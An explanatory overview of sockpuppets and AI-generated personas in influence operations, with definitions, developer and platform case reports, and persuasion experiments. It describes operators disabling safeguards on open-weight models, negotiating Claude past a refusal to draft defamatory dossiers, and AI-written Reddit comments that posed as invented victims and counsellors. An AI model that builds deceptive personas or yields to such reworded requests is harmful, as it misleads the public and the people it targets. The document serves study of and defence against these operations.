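# Sockpuppet accounts and AI-generated personas in influence operations

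## What sockpuppets and synthetic personas are

A sockpuppet is an online account run by someone who also runs at least one other account. In everyday use, the word refers only to an account that passes for an independent person. Governments, marketing firms, political groups and individuals have used sockpuppets to praise themselves, attack opponents or make an opinion look more common than it is. A synthetic persona is an invented person whose face, biography, voice or posts come from generative AI.

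Suppose a local newspaper reports a plan to close a shopping street to cars. Under the article, a commenter called Ellen R. writes that the plan will ruin the shops, and "Dave from the hardware store" and "mumof3" agree with her. One man runs all three accounts. They are his sockpuppets, and he is their puppetmaster. If a retailers' association pays him, and readers take the comments for the spontaneous view of the neighbourhood, the association is astroturfing, which means making paid or directed support look like a grassroots movement. If the association secretly keeps such accounts going in the town's Facebook groups for months to sway the council's vote, it is running an influence operation. The definition in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* covers any effort to influence public debate or political decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity.

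Real cases can be just as clumsy. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a thread in which one account says a blog may be the best it has ever read, a second account thanks it for the compliment, and a bystander tells the writer to quit talking to himself.

Bots and sockpuppets overlap but are not the same. A bot is an account that software operates, and it can be open about what it is, like an account named "Train delays" that posts train delays. Ellen R. deceives her readers even though a man types every word. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, also distinguish sockpuppetry from bot campaigns by whether the operator is a human or an automated agent, and add that human-like text generation is blurring the distinction. Impersonation differs from sockpuppetry because it borrows a real person's identity. A mayor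 whose voice someone has cloned can deny the recording, but there is no real Ellen R. to disown the account's posts. Anonymity alone does not make an account a sockpuppet in the everyday sense. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, point out that people under totalitarian regimes may have good reason to conceal who they are, and that misrepresentation begins only when the anonymous account pretends to be somebody else.

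Platforms police these accounts as "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Meta's 2018 definition covered groups of pages or people who "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that Meta has since narrowed its target to "adversarial threat actors", which leaves out much coordinated activity by people who post under their own names. The paper focuses on what it calls cyborg propaganda, in which real supporters post captions that an AI system has written for each of them. The supporters are genuine, and the deception lies in hiding the central direction behind their posts. In troll farms, by contrast, paid staff write posts by hand for people who do not exist.

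Before generative AI, operators had to build a convincing persona largely by hand. A stranger's photograph was an easy source for the face, but an investigator could trace it with a reverse image search. The persona also needed a matching biography and posting history, and operators in a hurry seem to have bought used accounts instead. Jacob Wallis, writing in a 2022 collection from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes 23,750 Twitter accounts that posted during weekday office hours in Beijing. They had used several languages until many of them switched to Cantonese in late 2019. Fluent language was even harder to produce. In the same collection, Ben Nimmo quotes a video headline from Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, that began "Humanitariandisaster". Large campaigns also used templates, and Kunst and colleagues list the traces these left, including duplicated wording, bursts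 of posts, thin account histories and little real conversation. Operators first used AI to make the faces. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020*, by Josh Goldstein and Shelby Grossman, reports that the first takedown of a network with AI-generated profile pictures "deployed at scale" came in December 2019, and that at least seven more followed in 2020. People, often hired, still did much of the remaining work, and Facebook and Twitter attributed at least 15 operations in 2020 to private firms. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do the writing as well. *IO Factory* (2026) describes groups of AI agents, which are LLMs connected to memory, tools and platform accounts, that keep stable identities over time.

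### Counting synthetic personas

In June 2024, Marchal, Xu and colleagues published *Generative AI Misuse*, the first systematic count of what people were doing with these tools. It analysed 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org, all parts of a company that makes generative AI. They found the cases with a proprietary tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and with a manual keyword search. Two researchers independently recorded the tactics in each report, then discussed their disagreements. Where the reporting allowed, they also recorded who was behind the misuse and one primary goal, which they describe as an educated guess.

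The team sorted the cases that involved human likeness by whether the output shows a real person or an entirely synthetic one, whether the depiction is static or interacts in real time, and what the actor does with it. A fake recording in which a real politician seems to speak to voters is "impersonation". A doctored photograph of a real celebrity is "appropriated likeness". "Sockpuppeting" means using generative AI to depict entirely synthetic personas and make them act in the world. The team's summary table defines it more loosely, as "create synthetic online personas or accounts", which would also cover a generated face on a profile that never posts.

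Sockpuppeting accounts for 31 of the 249 tactic uses in the table of tactics by goal, or about an eighth, compared with 55 for impersonation of real people. A single case could involve several tactics. Of the 31 uses, 12 were meant to manipulate opinion, 8 to make money, 4 to run scams, and 3 to support terrorism or extremism. Researchers' own demonstrations and attempts to gain reach account for 2 each. Text and images were the main media, with 18 and 17 mentions, against 7 for audio and 6 for video. This fits the typical product, a social media profile with a generated picture and description.

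Personas are more useful in large numbers, and Marchal and colleagues list "scaling and amplification" as a separate tactic. It includes running large networks of fake profiles that use LLM-written posts to engage with one another and with real users. The paper defines astroturfing as sockpuppeting combined with scaling. The same combination also covers bulk romance scams and botnets that earn revenue. The political version was rare in the data. Scaling appears 14 times for profit but only 5 times for opinion manipulation, so at most 5 of the 12 political uses of synthetic personas can have involved both tactics.

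The category is also more mixed than its name suggests. It includes automated callers that phone voters on a candidate's behalf and fake personas that write product reviews. It also includes videos in which dead people narrate how they died, although those people were real and the strict definition requires a synthetic person. The figure of 31 is therefore a poor guide to the number of covert networks.

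Press reports can't establish how far this count falls short of the true number. A journalist can write about a secret persona only after someone has exposed it, and well-disguised personas are less likely to be exposed. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert operations may go unreported, that companies may keep what they know to themselves, and that news outlets prefer sensational incidents. A larger sample does not solve the problem. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from two public databases and warn of the same reporting bias. They also note that both databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up slowly. For example, an account that spends a year becoming a trusted member of a forum produces no event until someone exposes it.

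The 2024 count is best read as history, because it predates most use of AI agents and its authors expected misuse to change as models became "more agentic". It shows that most press-reported misuse in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release needed little technical skill, and that invented people were already common in it.

### Shared control or an invented person

The word "sockpuppet" thus has two research definitions. Kumar and colleagues, who studied comment sections, define sockpuppets by their shared owner. Anyone who controls two accounts has two sockpuppets, even if both accounts have the same name and everyone knows they belong to one person. They call such open duplicates "non-pretenders" and accounts that pose as separate people "pretenders", and found both kinds in their data. Raszewski and De Kock adopt this definition but require that the owner run the accounts concurrently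 at some point. This excludes banned users who come back under a new name, which they treat as a separate problem called ban evasion.

Marchal and colleagues require a synthetic persona and are silent about how many accounts its maker has. The two definitions agree on fewer cases than one might expect:

| Case | Shared owner (Kumar and colleagues) | Synthetic persona (Marchal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
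| A reader with two accounts, both under her own name | Sockpuppets | No |
| Ellen R., Dave and mumof3, all typed by one man | Sockpuppets | No |
| A lone AI-generated commentator whose maker has no other account | No | Sockpuppeting |
| Forty AI-generated commentators with one operator | Sockpuppets | Sockpuppeting |
| An account that posts a clone of a real mayor's voice | Only if its operator has another account | No, impersonation |
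| Real supporters, one account each, posting AI-written captions | No | No |

The definitions disagree most clearly about the lone commentator, but this case is probably uncommon. Most people who set up a fake persona also have an account of their own somewhere, which makes them puppetmasters on a literal reading of Kumar's definition. The more practical difference is in the evidence required. Showing that two accounts share an owner takes traces such as IP addresses and login sessions, which platforms hold and outsiders mostly do not, whereas showing that a persona is synthetic takes evidence about how someone made the face or the text. An investigator can have either kind of evidence without the other, and counts based on one cannot be compared with counts based on the other. The simplest usage is "sockpuppet" for shared control and "synthetic persona" for the invented person.

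Neither definition requires bad intent. Malkamäki and colleagues judge that a sockpuppet posting daily political satire is unlikely to be strategic deception, since satirists normally let the audience know they are joking. Computer scientists also use the term for their own test accounts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), each "sock puppet" is an LLM instructed to act as a person of a given age, race, education, home town and political type, so that the researchers can study what a platform's algorithm recommends to such a person.

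### The Breakout Scale

None of these definitions covers whether an operation reached an audience. To assess that, many investigators use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo introduced in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* and refined in a 2022 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. The scale starts with how many communities see the operation's content and how many platforms it appears on. A community is a group of like-minded people who get news or other content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readership of a local paper. Platforms include social networks, traditional media and the statements of celebrities. Nimmo borrowed the idea of numbered categories from the system used for tropical storms.

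| Category | What has happened | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that retweet each other and nobody else |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to no response |
| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its content |
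| Four | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other high-profile figures amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a direct effect in policy, diplomacy or the physical world | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had staged |

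A partisan page with thousands of followers stays in Nimmo's Category One if all of them already agree with it and nobody shares its posts elsewhere, because the number of followers does not decide the category. An operation reaches Category Four when a newspaper puts its claim in front of new readers, even if the newspaper does not endorse it. Long operations move up and down the categories, so Nimmo grades them moment by moment. Secondary Infektion was in Category Two for nearly all of its existence, but jumped to Category Five with a single leak weeks before a British general election.

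Nimmo says the Breakout Scale measures "potential impact". Investigators can apply it to public posts and articles while an operation is still running, but it does not show that anyone changed their mind. He reasons that content can affect an audience only if the audience sees it, so a lack of exposure suggests failure, but exposure does not prove success. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six frameworks and finds that the Breakout Scale is one of only two with clear scoring instructions and the only one that counts communities. It also notes that the scale gives more weight to reach than to harm.

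That emphasis suits operations that aim to go viral better than those that use synthetic personas to make friends. An operator who places one persona in a single Facebook group and wins the trust of everyone there would still be in Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and proposes a framework that also covers conversations between individuals and AI systems, and how deeply an operation has become embedded in a community. It cites Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which reached a similar view in April 2025 after finding a commercial operation that used Claude to run fake personas for clients.

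## Case reports: AI-generated personas in real operations

Most of the public detail about how operators use AI personas comes from reports that AI developers and social media platforms publish on the influence operations they shut down. Developers can read what an operator typed into their models, and platforms can see the accounts.

### Personas for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that used Claude for more than writing. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for paying clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment, which Claude helped to create and keep consistent across platforms. When a real user posted something, the operator's system used Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or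 ignore the post, based on the client's goals. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, drafted prompts for image generators and judged the resulting pictures.

Anthropic found that the personas had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. This is the number of accounts the personas approached, and it doesn't show how many people answered. Nothing went viral, but the operator doesn't seem to have been aiming for that. The personas promoted moderate political views and kept up contact over a long period. Their narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, although Anthropic could not confirm a state's involvement.

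Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers nine more influence operations and lists influence sold as a service first among its trends. Three of the nine operations illustrate how much such work varies. The categories are Anthropic's ratings on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Who ran it | Fake accounts | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian election platform | Linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 on X | Artificial views, a fake news site, false dossiers | Two |
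| Fake local newsrooms | LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France | About 70 outlet accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts on X | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on about 70 websites | Two |
| Kenyan hashtag campaign | One unidentified operator | Not stated | Tweets in batches of exactly 50 | One |

The Istanbul company sold access to the Malaysian platform, and its documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The people behind it used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The system drew on census data and millions of voter records, and focused on disputes over race, religion and royalty. They also built dashboards to manage the fake X accounts. A user could set how many artificial views a target would receive, and Anthropic saw one request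 for a million views in support of the sitting prime minister. The request does not show that he or his staff ordered the views.

Accounts used only to inflate view counts need much less personality than the hundred or so personas in the 2025 operation, which had to be convincing in comment threads. The Malaysian platform put more of its writing into a news site called Malaysia Pulse. Claude rewrote genuine Malaysian reports for publication there under invented bylines, and the site also ran articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without naming their source. The operators also produced dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude refused some of this work, in one case after identifying a dossier as political defamation, but the operators then negotiated milder wording and continued. They also sought a contract with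 Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got it.

The LKM network imitated local journalism on a much larger scale. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and based others on real news stories, adding a political slant to suit each audience. Sometimes the network published the same story with opposite slants in different places. The articles carried the names of invented reporters, and the commenting accounts, many with AI-generated profile pictures, spread the links. The sites looked independent but shared hosting, which let Anthropic connect them to a single operator account. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

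The network's politics changed from country to country, as one would expect of a business with several clients. Anthropic suspects that at least one client had a stake in the Congo conflict, but it could not identify any of the clients. The 318 articles about Congo mostly supported its government, though they made up less than 4% of the known output. Most of the content Anthropic identified had drawn little visible engagement. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience, but the network had already published nearly 9,000 articles, so it may have been bad at attracting readers.

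The Kenyan campaign was much smaller. Its operator gave Claude a topic, talking points, hashtags and sometimes complete drafts, and Claude turned them into posts meant to sound like ordinary Kenyans. Many posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, though it considers a link to the ruling coalition plausible.

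### Accounts run by AI agents

In all four of these cases, people bought or built a service around a model that its developer could monitor. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a *New York Times* investigation by Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), described operators using models that no developer could monitor. Groups in China, Iran and Israel built AI agents from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

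Anonymous US officials told the reporters that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a republished version of the investigation, adds that people familiar with the campaigns considered them crude. Investigators concluded that states had backed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns, and traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

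One of those companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. A US security official told the *Times* that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts across the four platforms. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's upcoming national election and published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports a different version from IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and had handed control of them to agents. He said the agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success. Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research into how people could misuse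 models with weak safeguards. The model was DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name.

The two versions differ on the most novel part of the story, which is whether the agents opened the accounts themselves. If they did, they automated a step that platforms try hard to protect from bots. If IntelEye bought the accounts, the automation began only afterwards, and this campaign is a weaker example of agents handling every stage. Posting on both sides of an election could have been a technical test, an attempt to inflame the argument, or a product demonstration for clients, though the intention makes little difference to Israeli voters who argued with the accounts.

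It is similarly unclear how much the agents did in the Iranian campaign. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, and nearly 80,000 people followed them. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* describes an Iranian network of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers, that Meta reported removing in August 2026. The personas, anti-Republican memes and follower counts match so closely that this is very probably the same network, so its followers should be counted only once.

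The *Times* reports that AI agents generated the accounts. According to Axios, Meta made the more modest claim that operators used AI to create some of the content, including memes. A few people could have run the 35 accounts by hand. Meta called the campaign's reach "moderate", which is more than most state-backed campaigns achieve, but the operators failed in all their attempts to arrange collaborations with politicians and news outlets.

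### Invented institutions and journalists

A persona can also be an organisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI banned an unspecified number of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute and very likely originated in Russia. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably.

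Most of the deception on the website was plagiarism. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles that the site linked to its experts, and 34 were copied from other publications. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Other texts, including one about Germany's "Svetofor coalition", seem to be poor machine translations of a Slavic speaker's writing. *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", which is what Germans call that coalition.

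The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts and replies that promoted the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some appeared under the institute's name, and others came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The operators also used ChatGPT to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels, but not to write any of the articles on the site. Typical posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

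*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes two operations that got much further than most. In the Russian operation, an invented woman called Mia Clark fronted a Latin American think tank whose employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI rated it Category Five. The Iranian operation, rated Category Four, placed almost 100 articles by at least seven invented journalists in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026).

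### What case reports can show

A developer's report is strong evidence of how an operator used a model. For example, Anthropic could see that the Kenyan operator had settled the message before opening Claude and wanted volume and a natural tone from it. It is much harder for a developer to see what happened to the text afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that its view of an operation "ends once it's live", and that it then relies on public posts, data from other companies and outside reporting. Its statement that the Kenyan posts failed to reach or influence any real people therefore seems too strong. People read far more posts than they reply to, so a post with no replies may still have been read.

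Platforms such as Meta can count an account's followers, but they usually have to infer how the operator made the posts. Axios reports that Meta finds AI use in virtually every influence network it disrupts, so evidence of AI use is less informative to investigators than it once was.

These gaps also affect the Breakout ratings. In September 2026, Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. It put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels. The Malaysian platform also spread its material over several platforms, but Anthropic put it in Category Two because there was no evidence that real communities had picked up the material. A one-category difference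 can result from how the investigator applied the scale.

Operators often have better figures, but they also have reasons to inflate them. The Malaysian dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official's account, but these figures came from the operators' own tools, in a product they were trying to sell, and Anthropic could not verify them. Employees also have a reason to exaggerate their results to their bosses. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The people running the accounts also used ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports.

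The operators in OpenAI's October cases also left internal reports. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says they took credit for stories in news outlets and, in one case, for a response from a member of the European Parliament. When OpenAI looked into the impact of the campaigns the operators mentioned, those that placed stories in established media appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

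Anthropic found much the same pattern. Most of the content it discovered drew little or no authentic engagement, and the widest real reach came through state media that already had an audience. Because two developers found this, there is some reason to believe that using an existing audience works better than trying to create one. However, published articles are much easier to find than one-to-one exchanges, so the comparison probably understates what personas achieve by working patiently through such exchanges.

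The Russian operation's high rating reflects fact-checks and official denials, such as the Bolivian government's response to a fake recording about water cuts in La Paz. A denial is good evidence that the government noticed a claim, but poor evidence of how many people believed it. The Iranian journalists' articles often drew few comments or reactions, according to CyberScoop. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats whether such campaigns change public opinion as an open question.

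Developers' reports are no better than press reports as a guide to how common AI personas are. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had picked examples that clearly illustrated emerging trends. It also called them representative of broader patterns, but readers cannot check this without knowing how many cases it left out. Chance also affects which cases developers find. Anthropic, for example, found the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI. Developers also have a commercial interest in reporting cases that end in a successful ban.

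The largest gap concerns open-weight models. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, pointed out to the *Times* that no company can intervene when someone runs such a model on private hardware. The developer can't read the prompts either. Such an operation comes to light only if somebody notices the accounts or an insider talks. Even then, the evidence about its use of AI may come from the operator, as much of it did with IntelEye. Published cases therefore over-represent people who used ChatGPT or Claude. A decline in those cases could mean that operators had given up or had moved to models that nobody monitors.

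## Experiments and measurements: scale and persuasion

Case reports rarely show what an operation would have achieved without AI, so researchers have looked for comparisons elsewhere, for example by following one propaganda site before and after it adopted AI. They have studied whether AI raises an operation's output, whether people believe its personas are real, and whether the personas change anyone's mind.

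### Output

The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian-linked operation. It published under invented journalists' names and gave false stories a respectable-looking source, including one claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

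Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a US site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. From that day they used a language model to write new text, but still took the facts, quotations and images from other outlets, now mainly Fox News and Russian state media. The switch is easy to date because traces of the model's instructions sometimes appeared in the published text. One article included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The operators also had the model score news stories for importance, presumably to help them choose what to publish.

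After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months. Wack and colleagues chose those months as the baseline because the site had slowed considerably in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with that period would have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

The subjects changed too. US domestic news got less attention, and guns and crime got more, even after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. To measure variety, the team used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture, which is zero when an article belongs entirely to one topic and rises as it spreads over more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, a 55% increase that the paper overstates as "almost twice". This is an odd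 way to measure a site's range, because a site with one article purely about football and another purely about tax would score zero. The wider choice of source material is better evidence that the coverage broadened.

To find out whether quality suffered, the team surveyed 880 US adults, who read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after DCWeekly began using AI. Both sets of articles increased agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Since the older articles were copied from other outlets, the model had matched the work of professional writers. The survey didn't measure how many people read DCWeekly of their own accord or how it affected their opinions.

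Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* covers inauthentic pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, while their post volume halved. The typical pro-Russia account went from using two languages to six, and its posts contained many more images. More of these accounts also stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. Two Six concludes that operators are probably using AI to improve their posts rather than to multiply them. The typical account still got only one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts.

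These results are compatible with those from DCWeekly. A fake newspaper needs a steady supply of filler to look real, whereas an account that posts too much looks like a bot. AI reduces the work of writing, so an operator can produce more text or better text.

Two Six sells analysis of this kind and has published only a short description of its method. It reports an average precision of 86%, so about 14 of every 100 accounts it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 83%, so it missed about 17 of every 100 inauthentic accounts in its tests. But the only fake accounts such tests can include are those researchers have already identified, so they leave out the best-disguised ones, as press reports do.

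Two Six also left out "deep cover" accounts that discuss only another country's politics, and burner accounts that push a single story. AI personas could be used for either purpose. The choice of definition can greatly change the total. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that X took down one network of 200,000 accounts, about nine times the most that Two Six could have counted for both countries together.

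The steady count does not necessarily contradict the report by Frenkel and colleagues on agent-run networks, which mostly concerns actors that Two Six did not study. Two Six looked only at X and did not cover Iranian or Israeli operations. Only the Chinese campaign could appear in both, and a few hundred new accounts would be hard to notice in a total that fluctuates by thousands. Two Six says operators are "not widely adopting" agents to create accounts, which is consistent with a few early attempts. Still, its figures make it unlikely that agents have already multiplied the number of openly pro-Russia or pro-China accounts on X.

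### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta", so the researchers could measure persuasion by counting deltas.

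*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a largely automated process for replying to posts. The system skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. It then generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it went online, typically about 15 minutes after the system picked up the post.

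| Condition | What the models worked from | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from earlier posts | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, using a model trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
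| Human baseline | – | 3% | 2–3% |

Personalisation made no clear difference, and imitating the forum's successful writers seems to have made the replies less persuasive. All three conditions beat the human baseline, which was the share of people's direct replies to a post that led to a delta anywhere in the discussion below them. This baseline is fairly easy to beat because it includes hasty replies, while every AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. In a stricter comparison, the personalised replies did better than about 99% of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment.

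The published rates come from 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because the researchers dropped posts that later disappeared from the forum. If the three groups were about the same size, the rates are based on roughly 70 deltas. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or just under 8%. That figure includes comments outside the analysis, so it doesn't refute the published rates, but it shows how much they depend on which comments are counted.

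According to the write-up, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than a test in which readers have to decide whether AI wrote a text, but such tests point the same way. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) cites one with 13 models in which people could tell AI-written from human-written content only 42% of the time.

Besides making arguments, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 comments released by the forum's moderators. In 43% of them, the account claimed a social or professional identity or a personal history. They coded 65% of the comments as appealing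 to personal experience, which a language model does not have, and 75% as citing outside sources. The comments were more adversarial than human counter-arguments on the forum and made more claims to authority.

Jaidka and Ahmed could not tell which comments belonged to which condition, and they did not measure whether the invented personal histories helped to earn deltas. If these histories did help, some of the measured persuasion came from false evidence. A reader who changes his mind about policing because an invented survivor describes her case has been misled about a fact, even if the rest of the argument is good.

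The central ethical objection was that nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people would no longer trust the forum enough for it to work. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. The Zurich team replied that telling users about the experiment would have made it unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. The university's ethics committee had approved the project. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator, but it called the risks minimal and declined to block publication.

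Jaidka and Ahmed call the experiment "discontinued", but by their chronology the posting had ended before the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. The public learned of the experiment on 26 April, so the protest stopped only the publication of its results. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised, promised not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data. Reddit removed the accounts and considered legal action.

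A forum devoted to changing one's mind is unusually favourable to persuaders. Its users ask for counter-arguments, expect to read them and customarily reward good ones. Half of the AI comments ran to 226 words or more, which few people would read under a video in their feed. A delta doesn't show how much someone's view changed or whether the change lasted. The experiment doesn't show how a persona would do in a town's Facebook group, where nobody has asked it for an argument. It also didn't test personas that support each other, since the 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 threads.

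### Persuasion in other settings

There is much better evidence that AI can persuade people who have agreed to talk. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans had researched their subjects and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match a system limited to human writing speed and message length. A covert persona has to work within much the same limits, because ordinary people do not produce ten well-sourced facts within seconds.

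Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One of them argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this chatbot had moved users' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

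The participants knew they were using a chatbot, and a persona that people take for a friend might be more persuasive. But the persona would have to wait for the right subject to come up or raise it itself, and people soon tire of a friend who keeps bringing up the same economic policy.

### Automated personas and simulated citizens

The Zurich team still had a person approve every comment. In August 2025, Olejnik tested whether a small operator could do without people. He ran four small language models, of up to about 30 billion parameters, on ordinary hardware. He had each model write as eight personas, such as a far-right one with an aggressive style and a sarcastic tone. The models generated 11,520 replies in total, because each persona was used to answer 180 r/ChangeMyView posts and, separately, the comment that had changed each post author's mind. A further language model run then scored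 each reply from 1 to 5 on how well its style, tone and political stance fitted the persona.

The persona description affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When the personas had to answer a counter-argument, their replies kept more closely to their ideology and became more extreme. Olejnik concludes that fully automated production of influence content is already within reach.

The test shows that small models can produce such text cheaply, but it's weaker evidence that the personas were convincing. No human rated the replies. A version of Qwen3-30B scored them, and since that model was also one of the four under test, it scored some of its own replies. Repeating the scoring with the randomness turned off hardly changed the results, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Staying in character across 180 separate prompts also doesn't show that a persona can remember what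 it told someone months earlier.

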